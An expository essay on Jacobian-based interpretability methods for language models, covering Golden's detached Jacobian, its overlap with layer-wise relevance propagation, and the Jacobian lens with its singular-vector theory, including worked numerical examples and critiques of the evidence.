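A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. Layers turn these embeddings into an output embedding, and a final matrix turns the output embedding into a logit for every token that could come next. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, each embedding has 3,072 entries. For a text of eight tokens, the Jacobian of the output embedding consists of eight 3,072 × 3,072 matrices, one per token.

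In a bias-free denoiser, the Jacobian times the input gives back the output. This doesn't work for a language model, but Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, restores the equation by changing which quantities the derivative treats as variable. If xᵢ is the embedding of token i and y is the output embedding, Golden's matrices J⁺ᵢ satisfy

y = Σᵢ J⁺ᵢxᵢ

Together, these matrices form the detached Jacobian.

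### Three factors held fixed

The method needs a model whose linear layers have no biases, as in many open models. Every other operation in such a model has the form A(x)·x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x. Golden computes A(x) for the given input, treats it as a constant, and differentiates only the remaining x. This changes the derivative but not the model's output.

Normalisation layers rescale a vector to a standard size. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. If that divisor is held fixed, the layer multiplies every entry by the same number.

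The activation functions are smooth variants of the ReLU. Swish, for example, is x·sigmoid(βx), where β is a constant. The sigmoid acts as a gate with a value between 0 and 1, which Golden holds fixed. GELU has the same form with a different gate. Llama's SwiGLU multiplies two branches, Swish(Wx) and Zx, where W and Z are weight matrices. In the equations of an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), Golden holds the whole Swish branch fixed and differentiates only Zx.

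Attention lets each position in the text collect information from other positions. Its output is Σᵢ pᵢW_V xᵢ, where xᵢ is the vector for token i, W_V is a weight matrix, and the attention weight pᵢ determines how much token i contributes. A softmax computes the attention weights from queries and keys, which are vectors that also depend on the tokens. If the attention weights are held fixed, the output is a weighted sum of the vectors W_V xᵢ.

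### Why the ordinary Jacobian fails

The product J(x)·x is the rate at which the output changes when all the inputs grow in proportion. It equals the output if doubling the input doubles the output, as in a bias-free denoiser. Normalisation breaks this property because it removes the scale of its input.

As a simplified example, suppose the layer divides its input by the input's length. The input (3, 4) has length 5, so the output is (0.6, 0.8). With the divisor held fixed at 5, the layer multiplies by 0.2, which gives the same output. The ordinary Jacobian has the rows (0.128, −0.096) and (−0.096, 0.072), and multiplying it by (3, 4) gives (0, 0).

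But the ordinary Jacobian correctly describes the effect of small changes. Lengthening x doesn't change the output, and the ordinary Jacobian has a singular value of 0 in that direction. The fixed map has two singular values of 0.2, so it wrongly predicts that lengthening x would lengthen the output. Fixing a gate can even reverse the sign of the slope. At x = −2, Swish with β = 1 has a slope of −0.09, but with the gate fixed the slope is 0.12.

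The detached Jacobian divides the model's output for a given input among the input tokens, so it belongs with the attribution methods. Its rows are not the gradients that saliency maps show, and its singular vectors don't describe how sensitive the model is to changes in its input.

### Accuracy and cost

Golden reports a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in double precision for models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, the largest being Qwen 3 14B. The method also worked on Phi 4, Ministral, OLMo 2 and a distilled DeepSeek model. In the earlier version, which included a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, the errors were about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision. The errors shrink as the precision rises, as rounding errors would.

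Computing all the matrices for an eight-token text took about 10 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. Golden reports 20 seconds for Qwen 3 14B in double precision on a 40 GB GPU. The weights alone would need about 112 GB at that precision, so either the software kept some of them outside the GPU or one of the figures is wrong.

For longer texts, Golden uses Lanczos iteration, which finds the top singular vectors through repeated multiplication without storing the matrices. With Gemma 3 4B, this gave the top 16 singular vectors per token for texts of up to 100 tokens. On an 80 GB GPU, it gave only the top one for texts of just over 400 tokens. However, a few singular vectors no longer reproduce the output exactly.

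### "The bridge out of Marin is the"

Golden's main example is the unfinished sentence "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continues with "most". Each row of a detached Jacobian corresponds to one entry of the output embedding. Golden takes the rows with the largest norms and finds the tokens whose input embeddings have the highest cosine similarity with them, including "bridge", "Marin" and "is". The columns with the largest norms, decoded with the model's final matrix, give possible next words such as "most" and "first".

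The SVD gives much the same words. The right singular vectors decode to variants of "bridge", "Marin" and "is", and some tokens with no clear connection to the sentence. The left singular vectors decode to "most" and "first". Golden calls the tokens from the rows and from the right singular vectors "almost identical" in the earlier version and "similar" in the published one.

This agreement is largely a consequence of the singular values. Golden measures the stable rank,

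R = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

which is 1 for a rank-one matrix. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. The top right singular vector v₁ then accounts for a share 1/R of the summed squared lengths of the rows, or about 99% and 94%. This corresponds to a typical angle between a long row and v₁ of about 6 degrees in Qwen and 14 degrees in Llama. When the rows are nearly parallel to v₁, they have to decode to nearly the same tokens, so the match doesn't independently confirm that the tokens are the right ones. The matrices for later tokens can have higher stable ranks, and agreement there would be more informative.

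Decoding by similarity has its own weakness, because every vector, even a random one, has a nearest token. The result also depends on the arbitrary sign of the singular vector, since −v₁ has different neighbours from v₁. One could choose the sign that makes vᵢ·x positive and report the cosine next to each word.

The same procedure works on the output of any layer. In Golden's lists for Qwen 3 14B, the early layers decode to gibberish, recognisable words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit" become frequent by layer 25, and the predicted word, "only", becomes prominent later. The earlier version prints identical lists for Qwen 3 8B, so one of the two labels must be wrong. In Llama 3.2 3B, the stable rank of the map from the input to each layer falls steadily with depth, and the top two singular vectors begin at layer 11 to resemble those of the final layer.

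### An exact map that explains nothing

The reconstruction is accurate, but accuracy doesn't single out one map. The argument here isn't Golden's, and it takes one line to check. For a single non-zero input x with output y, the matrix

y·xᵀ/‖x‖²

gives exactly y when multiplied by x. It does so for any function whatever, including one that looks up its answers in a table. With k tokens, dividing the matrix y·xᵢᵀ/‖xᵢ‖² for each token by k does the same job.

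This empty map would also pass the other checks. Its stable rank is exactly 1. Its right singular vector is the token's own embedding, which decodes to that token, and its left singular vector is the output embedding, which decodes to the model's prediction. Low rank, input words in the right singular vectors and plausible next words in the left ones are therefore no evidence that a map shows how the model reached its prediction.

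The evidence must come from where the detached Jacobian differs from the empty map. For the Marin sentence, some later singular vectors in Qwen decode to "coast", "deck" and "span", which appear in neither the input nor the prediction. For the phrase "The broken", the second left singular vector in Qwen 3 4B includes Chinese words for a vase and a window. Golden found conceptually related words in other languages for 38 of the 100 phrases. For 21 phrases, which may overlap with those 38, the top left singular vector in both Llama and Qwen held common continuations, such as "the" and "a" after "To see". These continuations are closer to what the empty map would return.

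The detached Jacobian is also built from the model's own weights, and it reproduces the output of every layer and module. These properties rule out the empty map for the whole network, but they leave a choice of how to treat each product of two quantities that both depend on the input. For example, a SwiGLU unit that computes Swish(x₁)·x₂, with β = 1, outputs about 1.46 at the input (1, 2). The table shows three ways to treat this product.

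| What stays fixed | Row of the map | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish(x₁) | (0, 0.73) | 0 | 1.46 |
| x₂ and the sigmoid in Swish | (1.46, 0) | 1.46 | 0 |
| Half of each of the two maps above | (0.73, 0.37) | 0.73 | 0.73 |

All three rows reproduce the output exactly. Golden's choice gives all the credit to x₂, even though x₁ controls how much of x₂ gets through. Likewise, if a word matters because it makes the model attend to another word, fixing the attention weights gives all the credit to the other word, which supplies the content.

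Exactness also does not depend on training. A network with random weights has the same normalisation, gates and attention, so its detached Jacobian would reproduce its meaningless output just as well. A randomisation test would have to use the decoded words or the singular values instead of the reconstruction error.

Arcadia Science (2025), a biology research company, contrasts exact maps of this kind with integrated gradients and other methods it calls approximate. The contrast is misleading because integrated gradients also add up to an exact total, the change in output from the baseline.

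### Other inputs, and the order of the patterns

The earlier title called language models "locally linear", but the published version uses the more accurate term "pointwise" linear, because the detached Jacobian reproduces the output at one input and can be very different a short distance away. Golden argues that this matters less for language models because real inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens, so nobody needs to know what happens between them.

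This is a fair reason not to worry about tiny steps. But a user who wants to know why the model said "most" may ask what would happen if "Marin" were "Oakland". That much larger step changes the gates, attention weights and normalisation factors, and therefore the matrices for every token it affects. The user would have to run the model again to find out, because the detached Jacobian was computed for the original sentence.

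Ranking the singular vectors by singular value alone is another problem. For a single token, pattern i contributes σᵢ(vᵢ·x)uᵢ to the present output, as in a bias-free denoiser, so the size of its contribution depends on vᵢ·x as well as σᵢ. Golden uses this ranking and infers from the low rank that a few singular vectors can approximate the whole computation. That follows only if the embedding overlaps reasonably with those vectors. Ranking by σᵢ|vᵢ·x| and reporting how much of y the top patterns reconstruct would show whether the approximation holds.

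### Steering toward the Golden Gate Bridge

Golden also used the detached Jacobian to change what a model writes. The method computes the matrices at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", which the model would complete with "Bridge". It then multiplies the embeddings of a new, unrelated phrase by these matrices and mixes the result into the same layer's activation:

λ·f_L(x_new) + (1 − λ)·J⁺_L(x_steer)·x_new

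where f_L is the normal activation at layer L and λ sets the mixture. The remaining layers run as usual.

The published results are three pilot examples. Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Gemma 3 12B continued a sentence about a trip to New York with a Broadway show named "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". Llama 3.1 8B still mentioned the Grand Canyon in its sentence about Arizona but added a hiking trail named after the bridge.

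Golden takes this success as validation that the detached Jacobian captures actual semantic representations. The examples do show that the matrices contain something about the bridge that survives a change of input, but the empty map also contains this. When applied to the new phrase, the empty map returns the layer's activation for "The Golden Gate", scaled by the overlap between the two embeddings. This amounts to an ordinary steering vector, a fixed vector added to a layer's activation. A comparison with such a vector at the same strength would show whether the full matrices add anything.

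Golden has published the code, but independent replications are hard to find. The reconstruction follows from the algebra and hardly needs replication, but the word lists and the steering do need it, preferably with more phrases and with the empty map as a control.

### The same terms in relevance propagation

Researchers working on LRP had already fixed most of the same terms. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, wanted attributions that add up to the output, and asked where gradient×input loses or gains relevance in a transformer. They found two places. In a normalisation layer, the total relevance shrinks by the factor

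1 − Var/(ε + Var)

where Var is the variance of the layer's input and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Since ε is usually tiny, almost nothing gets through, as with the zero in the (3, 4) example. In attention, the total changes when the scores that determine the attention weights are correlated with the content of the tokens, which is likely because both come from the same embeddings.

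Ali and colleagues solved both problems by treating the normalisation factor and the attention weights as constants and then computing gradient×input. They showed that this is the same as applying the basic LRP rule to the resulting linear layers. Golden instead developed the technique from bias-free denoisers and a 2021 analysis of attention-only transformers by Elhage and colleagues.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares this form of LRP with AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024. AttnLRP splits the relevance of each product equally between the attention weights and the content, instead of holding the weights fixed. It then passes the weights' share back through the softmax to the queries and keys. The table shows how the methods treat each factor.

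| Factor | Golden | Ali and colleagues | LRP in Arras and colleagues | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation factor | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Attention weights | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Receive half the relevance |
| Gate in Swish or GELU | Fixed | Ordinary gradient | Fixed | Fixed |

For the gates, LRP again replaces a unit's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. For x·sigmoid(βx), that ratio is sigmoid(βx), which Golden holds fixed.

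Multiplying a row of the detached Jacobian entry by entry with the token's embedding gives an LRP attribution for one entry of the output embedding. The match is exact if the linear layers have no biases, the small stabilising term in LRP is zero, and LRP treats the Swish branch of SwiGLU as a constant. If LRP instead splits relevance equally between the two SwiGLU branches, the two methods differ at that step. An attribution for a logit is a weighted sum of these attributions, with weights from the model's final matrix.

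Golden's exact reconstruction is therefore LRP's conservation property applied to every output at once. Golden's contribution is to compute the whole matrix and take its SVD.

Two other papers show that the choice of rule is still open. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) contrasts AttnLRP with a version it calls CP-LRP, which sends no relevance through the attention weights, so it needs no rule for the softmax. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for elementary operations such as multiplication instead of whole modules, so LRP doesn't need a new rule for each new kind of layer. This makes LRP easier to apply, but someone still has to decide how to divide relevance between the inputs of a multiplication.

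### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues tested several methods on a task where the relevant word is known. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", for example, the verb must agree with "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet". They took about 28,600 Wikipedia sentences with at least one misleading noun between subject and verb, and used each method to explain the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms. The table gives the share of correctly predicted sentences in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

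| Method | BERT-large | GPT2-XL | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 64.1% | 77.9% | 88.5% |
| LRP with fixed attention weights | 56.0% | 82.3% | 74.7% |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 88.5% | 61.4% |
| Gradient | 55.5% | 57.9% | 27.5% |
| Gradient×input | 21.2% | 32.1% | 37.7% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

ALTI-Logit also fixes the attention weights and normalisation factors, but it doesn't trace relevance back through the layers that contain the activation functions.

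On Llama-3.2-3B, the model in Golden's Marin example, holding these terms constant clearly improves on ordinary gradient×input. Arras and colleagues didn't test Golden's matrices, but this result is the best available evidence that the rows of a detached Jacobian point to relevant words. AttnLRP did considerably better on the same model, even though its relevance needn't add up to the logit, because the softmax gives non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero and so acts like a bias that absorbs part of the relevance. A map that reproduces the output exactly can therefore be worse at finding the relevant word than one that doesn't.

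The order changes on GPT2-XL, where both methods with fixed attention weights beat AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues can't yet explain why the model families differ. Some of them helped develop AttnLRP, though the GPT-2 results don't favour it. The test assumes that the models rely on the grammatical subject to choose the verb form. This is plausible for sentences they get right despite the misleading nouns, but some sentences may contain other clues.

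The same sentences could also test the SVD. For each token, one could replace J⁺ᵢ with its first few singular patterns, recompute the attribution for the verb, and check how often the subject still ranks first. If one or two patterns were enough, the low rank would be evidence about how the model handles grammar. If the subject dropped out of the top two, the leading patterns would be missing the difference between "is" and "are", even if they reconstructed the output embedding well overall.

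## The Jacobian lens: averaged gradients for words, and their singular vectors

Golden's matrices must be recomputed for each text. The Jacobian lens instead averages ordinary Jacobians over many texts, which gives one matrix per layer that a user can apply to any input. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues developed the lens at Anthropic to find directions inside a language model that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, either next or later in the text (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). Each of these directions is an averaged gradient for one output. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues then analysed the singular vectors of the same kind of matrix in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026).

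### From a middle layer to a word

At each token position, a language model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model normalises this vector and multiplies it by a final matrix W to get the logits. The row w of W for a given word is that word's scoring vector.

Let h be the residual stream at a middle layer and at position t in a text. The Jacobian K = ∂h_final/∂h describes how a small change to h would alter the final residual stream, at the same position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues computed these Jacobians for 1,000 texts of 128 tokens. They averaged them over the texts, over the starting positions t, and over all the positions from t onward. If J_avg is the average, then

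lens vector of a word = J_avgᵀw

In any single context, the gradient of the score w·h_final is Kᵀw. Since w is the same in every context, averaging the gradients gives the same vector as averaging the Jacobians and then multiplying the transpose of that average by w. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that the lens vector is therefore, to first order, the steepest direction for raising the word's average score across contexts. This score isn't exactly the logit, because the final normalisation also rescales h_final by a context-dependent factor.

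To read an activation h, a user computes W·norm(J_avg·h), where norm is the model's final normalisation, and looks at the highest-scoring tokens. Replacing J_avg with the identity matrix gives the logit lens, an older method that treats a middle layer as if it were the last. *J-Space* (2026), an introduction to the Jacobian lens, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first at layers 22 to 24.

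### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

A plausible word in the readout doesn't prove that the model uses the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether it does with prompts that need an unspoken intermediate step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". They took the part of the activation that lies in the plane of the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", wrote it as two coordinates and swapped them at every token position, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's top prediction changed from 8 to 6.

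They repeated the test on 50 such prompts, with a random replacement from the same category each time. The swap put the matching answer first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The lens vector for "spider" might contain some of the vector for "8", so the swap might change the answer directly. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the lens vectors of the answers. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the layers, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer.

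### A small share of the activation

Lens vectors outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so together they can usually reproduce any activation, and it is more useful to measure how much a few of them can reproduce. Gurnee and colleagues searched for the best combination of lens vectors with no negative weights. After about 25 vectors, adding another helped no more than adding a random direction. These vectors explained at most 10% of the activation variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

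The part of a concept's vector that the lens captures holds little of the vector's variance but affects the answer more than the rest does. For 90 two-step prompts, the team built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged activations over texts that imply the concept and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then split each vector into a combination of 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping only the lens part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping only the remainder did so in 28%. The rate for the remainder fell to 6% when the team held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, so most of the remainder's effect seems to pass through the lens directions in later layers.

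### Averaging over future tokens

The lens differs from a next-word prediction partly because it includes effects on later tokens. Gurnee and colleagues examined versions that use only the effect at the current position or only the effects at later positions. Another version keeps the attention weights fixed, as Golden's detached Jacobian does. They measured how often variants of the lens recovered known intermediate concepts, and how much removing the corresponding direction changed the model's output.

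They describe the results as "fairly consistent" across these choices, so the main findings don't seem to depend on averaging over future tokens. Fixing the attention weights sometimes increased the effect of removing a direction. The amount of text made little difference. With only 10 texts, the lens already did better than the logit lens and the tuned lens, which trains its matrix to predict the model's output.

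### Lens vectors as mixtures of singular vectors

Ostrow and colleagues connect the lens vectors to the SVD with a short derivation. Write J_avg = UΣVᵀ, transpose it and multiply by the scoring vector w of a word:

J_avgᵀw = VΣUᵀw = Σᵢ σᵢ(uᵢ·w)vᵢ

This is the earlier identity for a row of the Jacobian, with U(c,i) replaced by uᵢ·w, the amount that uᵢ adds to the word's score.

The identity helps explain why Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the first third of the layers, the lens vectors of all words lay close to a small subspace and the readouts were mostly noise. W is the same for every layer, so the cause must be in J_avg. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, different words get similar lens vectors. Suppose σ₁ is 10 and σ₂ is 1, and two words have scoring vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) in the coordinates of u₁ and u₂. The scoring vectors are at right angles,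 but the lens vectors are (6, 0.8) and (8, −0.6), only 12 degrees apart. Relevance propagation with non-negative shares loses the difference between classes in a similar way, though the cause there is the propagation rule rather than an averaged Jacobian.

### Why averaging can reorder the singular vectors

The average of a word's gradients is the word's gradient under the averaged Jacobian. Singular vectors have no such property, because the SVD of an average isn't the average of the SVDs. Suppose that a network has the following Jacobians in two contexts:

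| | First row | Second row | v₁ | σ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 1) | 3 |
| Context 2 | (1, 0) | (0, −3) | (0, 1) | 3 |
| Average | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |

The second input has the strongest effect in both contexts, but its effects have opposite signs and cancel in the average, leaving only the weaker input.

Averaging can also remove the ranking. The average of a Jacobian with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) and one with rows (1, 0) and (0, 3) has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2). Its singular values are tied, so any direction can be v₁. Ostrow and colleagues generalize this to many matrices with the same steeply falling singular values, matched to the patterns in random order. As the number of matrices grows, the singular values of their average all approach the same number.

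Averaged gradients can be misleading too. With the Jacobians in the table, a word with the scoring vector (0.6, 0.8) has the gradient (0.6, 2.4) in the first context and (0.6, −2.4) in the second. Its lens vector is (0.6, 0), which is 76 degrees from both. The lens vector is still the best single direction for raising the word's average score, but it omits the second input, which has the larger effect in each context. To find strong effects of either sign, one could average KᵀK instead of K. In the example, this gives a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 9, whose top eigenvector is (0, 1).

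Ostrow and colleagues compared average Jacobians with individual ones in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. They used 96 texts from 16 sources, including Wikipedia in six languages, computer code, recipes and contracts. For each model, they computed 768 Jacobians from the middle layer to the last, one token ahead, and averaged them. They then plotted the top 100 singular values, and the subspaces of the top 100 left and right singular vectors, in two dimensions. They present these plots as visual evidence that an average Jacobian can differ greatly from the Jacobians it averages.

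This supports the warning about averaging, but the plots don't show the angle between v₁ of the average Jacobian and those of the individual Jacobians. The measurements also cover only one step ahead, while the lens averages over many later positions. This extra averaging could cancel more patterns or favour the ones that all positions share.

### Three factors that decide what survives

For a unit direction v, Ostrow and colleagues split the length of J_avg·v into three factors. In their notation, c is a context and τ is the number of tokens between the change and its effect. They average over τ from 1 upward, so their version leaves out the effect at the current position, which Gurnee and colleagues include. Let G_c be the average of K over τ within one context. The factors are

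a(v) = average of ‖Kv‖ over contexts and distances

ρ_τ(v) = (average of ‖G_c v‖ over contexts) / a(v)

ρ_c(v) = ‖J_avg v‖ / (average of ‖G_c v‖ over contexts)

The magnitude a is the typical size of the effect, whatever its direction. The lag coherence ρ_τ is 1 if the effect points the same way at every later token, and lower if it changes direction from token to token. The context coherence ρ_c is 1 if the effect points the same way in every context. The denominators cancel when the three are multiplied, so

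σ₁ = largest value of ρ_c(v)·ρ_τ(v)·a(v) over all unit directions v

Suppose a change along v has an effect along a single output direction. In one context, the effect is 4 on the next token and 2 on the one after. In another, the effects are −3 and 1. The average size of the four effects is (4 + 2 + 3 + 1)/4 = 2.5. The averages within the contexts are 3 and −1, with an average size of 2, so the lag coherence is 2/2.5 = 0.8. The overall average is 1, so the context coherence is 1/2 = 0.5. The size of the effect in J_avg is the product, 2.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.

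Lag coherence is likely to be high for a document's topic and low for a word's part of speech. Context coherence falls when the surrounding text changes what a feature does, as in Ostrow and colleagues' example of a prompt that begins by declaring that today is "opposite day".

Ostrow and colleagues also use the theory to explain some results from Gurnee and colleagues. When Claude had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens read out "orange". Ostrow and colleagues suggest that this happened because such an instruction affects every token in the same way. This is plausible, but they didn't measure the lag coherence of "orange" in Claude.

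The theory also makes the low share of activation variance less surprising. J_avg describes how the output responds to a change along a direction, while the variance depends on how much the activations move along it. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the directions that remain after averaging can account for almost none of the variance or almost all of it, for the same Jacobians. The theory is therefore as compatible with the 10% limit that Gurnee and colleagues found as it would be with 90%.

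The split into factors is exact for any set of matrices, so it holds for language models, but it doesn't show which factor matters most in them. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead explains the readout as predictions about a few concepts over a short stretch of future text. Ostrow and colleagues object that the argument assumes Gaussian activations, while real activations contain a few enormous values. Even if that derivation fails, the horizon could still be short. When effects fade quickly, the nearest tokens dominate an average over later tokens, so lag coherence has less influence on which directions survive the averaging.

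### Tests with known hidden variables

To test the theory, Ostrow and colleagues generated sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process in which unseen variables change at random and produce the visible tokens. In most of the tests, three variables each moved around a ring of eight positions. At each step, a variable continued its motion with a probability called its persistence, and otherwise jumped to a random position. About one token in five revealed the positions of all three variables, and the rest revealed nothing. To predict the next token well, a model has to store the last revealed positions and update them.

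Ostrow and colleagues tested a Bayes filter, which is the best possible predictor, and small two-layer transformers on the task. The three factors can be calculated in advance for the Bayes filter. The researchers changed one factor at a time and checked whether the singular vectors of the lens matched the hidden variables in the predicted order.

| Property varied | Values | Factor affected | Result in the transformers |
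|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 | Magnitude | Predicted order in every run |
| Positions moved per step | 0, 2, 4 | Lag coherence | Predicted order in every run at the first layer, and in all but one at the second |
| Consistency of a key that can flip the visible state | 0, 0.75, 1 | Context coherence | Predicted order, but noisier |

In the third test, each variable had only two states, and a visible key showed whether the next token would reveal the true state or the opposite one. For a variable with a consistency of 0, both happen equally often, so their effects cancel in the Bayes filter. In the transformers, the context coherence of that variable was much higher than the theory predicted, and that of the more consistent variables was lower. Some singular vectors also matched other patterns, such as whether the current token revealed anything.

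Ostrow and colleagues also used their formula to predict when two variables would swap places in the ranking. One variable moves a quarter of the ring per step and has a persistence of 0.95. The formula predicts that a variable with no steady motion will overtake it when the second variable's persistence exceeds about 0.65. The Bayes filter matched their predictions closely. In 220 transformers, the swap happened at a persistence up to about 0.07 away from the predicted value, in opposite directions at the two layers.

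These are good tests of the mathematics, because the predictions came before the measurements and the SVD was computed without information about the hidden variables. However, Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only toy models. Their variables were independent by design, so in the Bayes filter each one has its own singular vectors. Concepts in a language model often occur together, and their directions needn't be at right angles, so a single singular vector could mix several of them.

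They also propose a variation for features that averaging cancels out. It multiplies the effect at distance τ by a rotating factor, e^(−iωτ), before averaging, so that effects rotating at rate ω add up. In the toy task, this brought out the moving variables at the expected rates, though the plotted results come from one run. In a language model, it might help find grammatical features that change from word to word.

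### Labels, and directions without a word

A lens vector comes with a label, which makes it much easier to test than a singular vector. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", they knew in advance that the answer should be 6. They would have had no such prediction for reversing the component along, say, the seventh singular vector.

Labels also have drawbacks. *J-Space* lists several, including concepts that need more than one token, words with several meanings, and the same concept appearing in another language. The vector for a label may also differ from the direction the model uses. In another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, swaps worked well for countries and poorly for number words. They suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers elsewhere, or that its working representation of a number doesn't line up with the lens vector for that token.

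There is further evidence that word labels are only approximate. Gurnee and colleagues compared lens vectors with directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned from activations without reference to words. At some layers, the autoencoder directions closest to the lens vectors produced a stronger response in the next layer than the lens vectors did. The researchers take this as a sign that the learned directions may be closer to those the model uses.

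The toy experiments provide the best argument for singular vectors. Each informative token stood for a combination of all three positions, so its lens vector would have mixed the three variables, while the SVD separated them. In a language model, a singular vector might similarly represent a change that affects many words at once, such as a switch from English to Chinese, though this is speculative.

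Someone who finds such a direction can still look for words that describe it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) does this for directions from another source. It approximates each direction with a few lens vectors, and also ranks all words by the dot product of their lens vectors with the direction. For a right singular vector, the identity gives this dot product immediately:

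vᵢ·(J_avgᵀw) = σᵢ(uᵢ·w)

Ranking words by their match with vᵢ is therefore the same as ranking them by how much uᵢ raises their scores. The list shows which words vᵢ tends to make the model output, but not which features of the text activate it. The sign of vᵢ is arbitrary, so the words at the bottom of the list matter as much as those at the top. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* reports the words at both ends for its directions.

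Adding the same vector to every scoring vector leaves the probabilities unchanged but shifts every lens vector, which can alter the result of a swap. The singular vectors of J_avg avoid this problem because they don't depend on W. But they are ranked by how far they move the final residual stream, and v₁ could move it a long way while hardly changing the relative scores of any words. Centring the rows of W·J_avg before taking the SVD deals with both problems. Ostrow and colleagues used centred scores for their toy transformers.

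The evidence from real language models is stronger for the lens vectors for words than for the singular vectors, because Gurnee and colleagues changed the models' answers with lens vectors, while Ostrow and colleagues ran no interventions on language models. One could compare the two by removing the top 10 singular vectors on the two-step prompts in one run and the 10 most active lens vectors in another, then counting how many answers change in each.

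Readable words can also be uninformative. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* kept only the largest values in the lens readouts for GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. By the post's own measure, the Jacobian lens then came out ahead at 7 of 11 layers, but only nine different words ranked first across all the prompts, all generic filler. The post traces them to a few dimensions in which GPT-2's activations are always very large, and also reports mistakes in its analysis. If one entry of h is huge for every prompt, J_avg·h points in nearly the same direction every time, so the top words hardly change. Comparing each readout with the average over unrelated prompts would help show which words are specific to a given prompt.
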